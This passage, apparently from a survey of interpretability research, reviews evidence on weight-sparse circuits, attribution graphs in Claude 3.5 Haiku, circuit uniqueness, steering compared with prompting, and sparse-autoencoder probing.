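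A small circuit can still be a poor explanation of how the network works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results on tasks in ordinary language, such as choosing a pronoun to match a name, but gave four lines of evidence that the pruning algorithm produces unfaithful circuits. Pruning rewards a circuit for solving the task, so if a smaller part of the network can solve it by a different method from the one the full network uses, the algorithm may select that part. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

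The benefits of removing weights after training, or pruning, are less clear. Pruning a trained vision transformer leaves its circuits with far fewer weights but no fewer nodes. Further training alone can change other measures of interpretability about as much as pruning does, so a fair comparison needs a dense network with the same amount of further training.

### Explaining one weight at a time

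A circuit describes what a weight does in a single task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether one short description could cover everything a weight does. They set the weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

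They then restored the weight only where the rule applies and calculated

recovery = (loss undone by the partial restoration) / (loss caused by removing the weight)

A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect and its opposite recovers at most 25%. It also can't apply to more than half of all token positions, because otherwise a rule such as "always" would pass. The strictest test requires a rule to hold up reliably on ten new samples of text:

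| Model | Share of weights set to zero | Pass on the original text | Pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | about 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | about 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from Drori | none | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | none | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture and training text, so they provide the best comparison. The sparse model's rate is less than twice the dense model's on the original text but more than six times as high on the strictest test. Most of the dense model's apparent successes came from rules that fitted one sample by chance. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

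The percentages cover only nonzero weights, and the dense story model has about 50 times as many as the sparse one. About 1.5 of every 100 weights in the dense model pass the strictest test. The sparse model has about two nonzero weights for every 100 in the dense model, and 9.6% of them pass, or about 0.2. By this rough count, the dense model has more explained weights, but they make up a much smaller share of the weights someone would need to understand.

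The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and nearly all of them depend on one token or its immediate neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules can't express whether a phrase refers to a person, so a weight that responds to this would fail. The results so far come from small models, so it is unknown whether the same difference would appear in a large one.

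### More varied training data

Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed in 2020 that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. They called this the diversity hypothesis. For example, a network that sees only one kind of obstacle can rely on an accidental detail of its appearance, but a network that sees many kinds does better to learn what makes something an obstacle.

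The researchers tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so they could keep the game and the network the same and change only the number of training levels. For each number of levels, they trained two networks. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network, without knowing how many levels it had trained on.

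Networks trained on more levels had more interpretable features and did better on new levels. With only 100 training levels, many features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the network seemed to have memorised how long each level took. Hilton and colleagues saw these results as support for the hypothesis, which they still called highly unproven. The features were combinations of neurons picked out by a separate method. The researchers gave lower ratings to features that focused on objects irrelevant to the game, even though such features could still be easy to describe, so the ratings partly measured whether the network had learned something sensible.

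Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on a large language model. It would require training several models on the same amount of text while varying only the number of topics, styles or sources. A model trained on fewer sources might also perform worse, so it would be hard to tell whether variety or capability explained any difference in how easy the models were to read.

### Data for training and data for testing

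testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a different argument, about the text on which researchers examine a trained model. The post responds to Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues, whose results depend on the prompts and documents they used. It argues that an explanation should predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, since those are where unexpected and harmful behaviour is most likely.

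It suggests testing explanations on random words, system prompts, unusual tokens that trigger strange behaviour, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes, as a simple baseline, that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

The post proposes these tests but does not carry them out. They would take much less work than retraining a model, because a researcher could keep the neurons and their descriptions and change only the text. If the descriptions predicted activity well on ordinary web pages but poorly on attempts to bypass safeguards, the original success rate would hold only for ordinary text. This would not show that the model had become less structured, since its weights would be the same.

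### Human tests on larger image models

Larger networks might be easier to read because they have room for more specialised neurons. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with more than 1,900 people and nine image models. The oldest model was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1.

A participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then had to decide which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people saw each unit, and the study collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units. The models differed in several ways:

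| Comparison | Main difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 million or 89 million parameters | architecture |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 | 1 million or 400 million training images | training task |
| ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 | training to resist misleading changes to images | little else |

People scored about 80% on all nine models when the examples were real images, and the differences between models were too small to matter in practice. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. For every model, images made by feature visualization helped people less than real images did, although training for robustness made the generated images more useful.

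The 80% also came from an easy version of the task, in which one new image was among the unit's strongest activators and the other among its weakest. When Zimmermann and colleagues used images with less extreme activations, performance fell sharply. A model whose units are clear only at the extremes would still get a high score on the easy version.

In 2024, the same research group replaced the human participants with an automated score that agreed well with their responses, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. This much larger sample strengthens the evidence that scaling up doesn't generally make networks easier to read, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differed in design and training.

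These results are hard to reconcile with Cammarata's. 高 reports that more than 99% of last-layer neurons in modern designs such as ConvNeXt were clear, while Zimmermann and colleagues found ConvNeXt no easier to interpret than the original InceptionV1. Zimmermann's team picked units from layers throughout each network, and their participants had only 18 example images. Cammarata's team used better tools and could study a neuron for as long as they liked. A neuron for V shapes might look clear to Cammarata's team but puzzle someone who sees nine pictures of cats, cars and flames. Giving new participants the same blinded test on Cammarata's retrained networks would show how much of the difference comes from the networks.

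Language models need a separate test because inneratom-ai found that larger ones use more neurons on each token. This could make them harder to read even if their individual neurons became clearer with size.

### Two networks that draw the same picture

The training method can also change a network's internal structure without changing what it produces. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that draw the same image. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Because the input is just a position, a researcher can display any neuron's activity as a picture and inspect the whole network by eye.

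One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing their favorites from a set of random variations. The other had the same architecture, but the researchers trained it to reproduce the finished image using gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Its output was almost identical.

The networks from Picbreeder had much clearer structure. In one that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest intact. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the conventionally trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network duplicate the same computation, for example by drawing each half of a symmetrical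 face separately, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

The experiment held the architecture and the final image constant but changed more than the learning algorithm. The Picbreeder networks had produced many other images before the skull, and people may have favoured networks whose variations looked interesting. The conventional network was trained to reproduce only one picture, so nothing in its training encouraged it to represent a mouth as something that can open. If the diversity hypothesis is right, training it on a series of varied skulls might have made it more orderly without changing the algorithm.

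The comparison covered only a few images, chosen from a site where people had already selected the most appealing results. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may also have fractured representations, but they did not test this by training two such models in different ways. Their experiment does show that a network's outputs aren't enough to judge how readable it is, since two networks can draw the same skull and be very different inside.

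## Case studies of circuits and how often they succeed

A readable neuron by itself explains little about a behaviour. A circuit is an attempt to explain how parts of the network work together to produce that behaviour. Success rates are harder to find for circuits than for neurons, because nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours to sample from, and researchers mostly publish the circuits that worked.

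### Finding a circuit and testing it

Researchers usually start with a pair of prompts that differ in one detail. For example, a language model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In activation patching, they run the model on both prompts, copy one unit's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how far the model's preference moves from "are" towards "is". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that every unit needs its own run, which takes too much compute for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

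Attribution methods estimate all these effects at once:

attribution of unit v = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) and v(x′) are the unit's activations on the two prompts, and m is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The derivative is how fast m changes with the unit's activation. The formula gives a straight-line estimate, so it can be badly wrong if the effect is curved. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two activations. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the given prompt, and needs only one pass.

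The units with the highest attributions become the candidate circuit, which then has to pass tests as a group. Arora and colleagues use two standard ones. For faithfulness, they hold every unit outside the circuit at its average activation and check how much of the model's preference survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that all the units are at their averages. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 4 points and has no preference with all units at their averages. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 points and the rest of the model gives 1 point, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.25, so the circuit leaves out units that can produce a quarter of the preference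 by themselves.

The type of ablation can change the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed nothing, because these neurons have nearly the same activations on every question. A comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this. The model needs the steady signal they supply, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital.

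### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested how small a circuit could be in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence, some with a second noun as a distractor, as in "the secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they calculated attributions on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These counts exclude the attention heads that carry information from the noun to the verb.

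Earlier work found that circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the earlier work treating the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons, even though those coordinates have no special role. Using the activations inside the block instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

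The connections are less compact. When Arora and colleagues also restricted which neurons could influence each other, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

In 2025, Anthropic applied circuit methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the case studies. Each attribution graph in these papers covers how the model produced one token on one prompt, not how it performs a whole task.

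The graphs describe a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents.

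The replacement is far from exact. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best transcoder matched the original's most likely next token in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only fairly hard cases, where the original model predicted the token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns into the replacement model, hold them fixed, and add error nodes. Each error node contains the difference between an MLP block's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the latents explain the computation.

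With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is linear:

effect of latent s on latent t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Adding up these effects, together with those of the input tokens and error nodes, gives the total input to latent t. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output. Researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand. Ameisen and colleagues show the cost of pruning for a prompt about an acronym:

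| Nodes left in the graph | Share of important input explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The right-hand column shows what share of the input to influential nodes comes from tokens and remaining latents rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. In a graph small enough to read at a glance, about 40% of this input is unexplained.

### From Dallas to Austin

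Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model produced "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

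A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is stronger evidence than the suppression, because damage to the model could easily cause a wrong answer but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state.

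Arora and colleagues repeated the case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons. They found 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones from Claude. For five of the six, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron for naming capitals could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

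Finding the same intermediate step in two models with two kinds of unit is good evidence that it is real. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of those the method found, and the researchers already knew which groups to look for. The replication confirms the main steps of the account but leaves the other 234 neurons unexplained.

### Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the share is hard to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" has no fixed threshold. They also chose the prompts, so the share for a random sample of the model's work could be higher or lower.

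Lindsey and colleagues drew their published case studies from their successes, and they describe them as a biased sample. Even in these cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one well-known example, the model plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it starts writing the line. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a latent for the planned word.

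Many of the failures involve attention. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

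Other failures come from the transcoder. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The latents can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A graph also leaves out inactive latents, even though a model may invent an answer because its latents for being unable to answer were suppressed.

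Short steps in a graph are more reliable than long chains. Across pairs of latents, the graph's influence values correlated at 0.72 with the effect that ablating one latent had on the other. When the researchers perturbed both models in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

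### Larger samples and automated explainers

Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours, which makes large samples impractical. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each latent in a graph of Gemma-2-2B and sort the descriptions into groups. To check the groups, they had a language model identify which of ten latents belonged to a given group. It succeeded 81–83% of the time for automated groups of about the same size as the human ones, 67% for the human groups and 22% for random groups.

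They then tried the method on 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, and it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the relevant latents were in the graph but the language model had not grouped them. Strengthening the group made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing it made that answer less likely.

This result counts every prompt, so it shows that the Dallas case was not just luck. But researchers already knew the method worked on questions of this kind, and finding one expected step was enough to count as success. GPT-5 mini was also given the question, so it could infer which state or country to look for. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had found.

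Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, which is closer to an unselected sample. Another language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers reviewed the ten it picked out, two of which seemed interesting to them. In one, latents for rivers were active before the model completed the name "North Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The search was for surprising graphs and would have missed clear but ordinary ones, so two in 1,000 is not the method's success rate. Estimating that rate would require judging a random sample of the graphs.

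Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested AI agents' explanations of circuits against known answers. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. An agent received each circuit and had to explain its components by observing them, forming hypotheses and testing these with interventions. The best agent chose the right role, out of five, for 79% of the 163 components. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%.

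The agents were worse at explaining the components in words, where the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The best result for describing what a whole circuit does was 83%. The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but often did not test them properly, for example because their code did not run. These circuits had only two components on average, and the agents did not have to find them. In a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, the best agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 components.

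Published circuits are a less reliable standard for checking explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain six published circuits. Its answers often agreed with the human experts' answers, but Claude could recite at least one of the circuits from memory. Some disagreements also raised doubts about the human labels. Experts had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but it gave that token the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

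### Circuits that change with the example

A circuit that explains how a model does a task should recur across examples of that task and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani checked both properties in five models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they defined that example's circuit as the 10% of units with the highest attributions.

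When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the same units recurred across a task's examples, but the circuits were not specific to the task. With one attribution method, a median of 88.6% of the units in an example's circuit appeared in at least half of the examples. But ablating a different task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. These circuits therefore mostly contained parts that the model needs across tasks.

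In circuits made of neurons, ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, but only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. The circuit for subject-verb agreement may be compact partly because the test sentences were similar. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one variant of a task was faithful on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

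The choice of attribution method also affects which circuit is found. For heads and blocks, Li and Subramani found that two methods applied to the same task gave circuits that shared only 23% of their combined units, while one of those methods applied to different tasks gave circuits that shared 56% on average. Similarity between the circuits for two tasks might therefore be due more to the method than to the tasks.

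### Modular addition, the best case

Small networks trained on modular addition are the closest to being fully explained. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers can check an explanation on every possible input. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote down the algorithm used by a small transformer trained with p = 113.

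The network represents each number n as a point on a circle, at an angle of θₙ = 360kn/p degrees, where k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network does this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which reaches a maximum of 1 when c is correct. On a single circle the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network adds the scores from several circles with different values of k. A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

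Other networks solve the same problem differently. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues named the method above the "Clock" and described another, the "Pizza", which starts by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling that angle gives 14, which is the same as 2. The method fails when the points are opposite each other, like 9 and 3, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. Using several circles helps with this too, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

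The two algorithms can give the same answers, but researchers can distinguish them by experiment. The average lies at a distance of |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| from the centre of a circle of radius 1, so the strength of the signal depends on the difference between the two numbers in the Pizza but not in the Clock. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), small changes to the training settings or starting values can lead a network to learn a different algorithm, and a model can run several at once. A complete explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that behaves identically.

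Addition in a large language model is less tidy. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues checked these latents on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that many of the labels they had chosen from ordinary text alone were wrong.

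### Many explanations that pass the same tests

The usual tests may not single out one explanation, even for one fixed network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

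They began by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR. They searched for groups of neurons that could represent an algorithm's intermediate steps, and tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network. A match passed if the two outputs always agreed. Both algorithms had matches that passed, 159 in total.

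As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

XOR is an unusually easy test because it has only four inputs. A random table of four outputs would match it one time in 16. Modular addition with p = 113 has 12,769 input pairs, which would rule out far more wrong explanations. Many of the 85 circuits may also be nearly the same, since adding a connection that has no effect to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. The very large counts are therefore weak evidence of how many substantially different explanations a language model has.

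A language model can have more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". They searched for one circuit that picks the right name, then for another that shares as few connections with it as possible. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, of which they shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero.

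This shows that either circuit can do the task alone, but not that the full model uses both. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. The connections the two circuits share may be essential, or the rest of the network, when left on, may interfere with the second circuit. The search may also have found a method that the full model doesn't use, a doubt Drori raised about weight-sparse circuits.

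Yavuz found that the small groups of neurons that demonstrations often rely on can contain separate subsets that each produce the same effect. In an example from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons makes it answer "Simba", the intermediate step, while removing 18 random neurons does not. Yavuz did not test those 18 neurons but ran similar experiments on three smaller models, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Replacing the activations of a full group with those from the question's first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of these 28, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had between four and eight neurons, depending on the model.

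Méloux and colleagues discuss the counterargument that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If it predicts what a network will do and lets someone control it, it may not matter that another explanation works equally well. For example, classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Chen and colleagues likewise say their results do not invalidate the search for circuits, since each circuit is one valid account among many.

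The reply is convincing as long as the explanations agree about whatever a person wants to predict or change. If they predict different effects from removing a neuron, an experiment can rule out at least one, and any test that both passed was too weak to tell them apart. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour may still need more than one valid explanation. In GPT-2, for example, researchers found backup attention heads that do little until the main ones are ablated and then take over their function.

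## Whether the explanations predict and steer behaviour

An explanation that isn't unique can still be useful if it helps someone predict or change what a network does. Researchers test this mainly through detection and steering. In detection, they use a unit's activation to recognise something in the text, such as a harmful request. In steering, they change the activation and check whether the model's output changes as the unit's description implies.

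Both tests need a baseline, because a simpler method might work as well. For example, asking a model to write about bridges may work better than strengthening a latent for bridges. A latent that does worse than the baseline might represent nothing in particular, or something other than its description. It could also be real and correctly described, but unnecessary for a task that a simpler method can do.

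### Steering compared with prompting

To steer with a latent, researchers usually add its direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

x_steered = x + αmd

Here d is the latent's direction, m is a typical size of its activation, such as the maximum, and α is the steering strength.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with prompting, finetuning and several other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took its concepts, in sets of 500, from the descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

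The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0. An answer that describes the Golden Gate Bridge well but ignores the question therefore scores 0. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

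Prompting did best, followed by finetuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. They also did worse than difference-in-means, a very simple method that finds a direction from labelled examples:

d = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

We learn little about the latents by comparing them with prompting, because these models are trained to follow instructions. Difference-in-means is a more informative baseline because, like a latent, it steers by adding one direction. It used only 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for each concept and was competitive with finetuning and prompting. Useful directions for many of these concepts must therefore exist in the layers they tested, but the latents with matching descriptions were often not the best way to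 find them.

Sparse autoencoders also did worse at detecting the concepts in new text. The test included passages in which a related word had a different meaning, much as a test of a detector for financial banks might include passages about river banks.

### Interpretability scores and steering scores

If clear descriptions reflect structure that a model uses, dictionaries with better descriptions should also steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) with 90 dictionaries, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each dictionary an automated interpretation score, then steered the model with 100 of its latents and scored the answers as in AxBench.

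They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

The correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If no scores were tied, the more interpretable of two dictionaries would also be better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The relationship is probably real, but too weak to make interpretability a reliable way to choose a dictionary for steering.

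The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, which had about 50 active latents per token (τ = 0.54). It was slightly negative in dictionaries with about 520 or 820 active latents, but with only 15 dictionaries at each level, neither of these two values was clearly different from zero.

The two scores are also not fully independent, because the concept a latent is supposed to add comes from its description, so a wrong description can lower both. But each steering score comes from a small sample of latents and instructions, and this noise would make a true correlation look weaker.

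### Choosing latents by their effects

Many latents may steer badly because they have little effect on the output, however clear their descriptions are. Wang and colleagues therefore strengthened one latent at a time and measured the change in the model's confidence. In their preferred version, this is

ΔC = log(p_before / p_after)

where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If strengthening a latent lowers this probability from 0.6 to 0.3, ΔC is log 2, or about 0.69. They sorted latents by the size of the change, in either direction, and kept the group that steered best.

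They compared this with the output score, an earlier measure of how much a latent promotes the tokens most closely associated with it. The maximum steering score is 2:

| How the researchers chose latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection by effect | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

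Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. In a direct comparison, the scores in the bottom row are 13% to 41% higher than those in the row above. Some of this improvement may come from trying several groups and keeping the best.

Even the selected latents steered poorly in absolute terms. An answer scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency, so an average of 0.399 means that at least 60% of the answers got a zero on one or more of these. For the unselected latents in Gemma-2-2B, the share was at least 87%.

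After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability scores alone are not enough for choosing a dictionary, though they still expect descriptions to be useful for tasks such as filtering data. However, the interpretability score still covered the whole dictionary, while the new steering score covered only the selected latents, so among latents with strong effects, those with clearer descriptions might still steer better.

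Steering can also fail because a latent is poorly described. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, and came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of extra weights. They call this a partial rebuttal of AxBench. It suggests that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than the ones found using the original labels.

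The improvement weakens one attraction of sparse autoencoders, their ability to find directions without labelled examples. If a researcher needs labels to choose the right latent, difference-in-means or finetuning may be simpler. Prompting also outperformed LoRA in AxBench, so latents that come close to LoRA still perform worse than prompting.

### One vector that steers for four tasks

Successful steering doesn't prove that a description is right. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model to do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If the vector represented one concept, adding more of it should have produced more of that concept. Someone who tested it at only one strength would have given it a label that did not fit its effects at the other three.

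Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task, but their sum steers for an unrelated task. This conflicts with the idea that adding two directions combines their concepts.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they aren't evidence of how often latents or neurons do the same. Most people who steer with latents try several strengths, usually to find the one that works best. They could test a latent's description more thoroughly by checking that other strengths produce weaker or stronger versions of the same effect, and that the latent still works as expected alongside other latents.

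### Probing and harmful requests

Detection avoids these complications, since it only reads the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on latents with classifiers trained on raw activations under four difficult conditions: few labelled examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They expected latents to help because a classifier restricted to meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

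On average, the latents did worse in every condition than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on the raw activations. They did better on some datasets, either by luck or because they made something useful easier to find. To check whether these wins reflected a reliable advantage, Kantamneni and colleagues combined several methods into ensembles. The ensembles that included latents did not consistently beat those without them.

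Latents also seemed useful for finding spurious correlations (patterns that predict the labels only by accident) and for spotting low-quality datasets, but simple methods without an autoencoder gave similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say that future autoencoders may be more useful than current ones. They criticise the common practice of judging autoencoders by proxies such as reconstruction error instead of by improvement on important real-world tasks.

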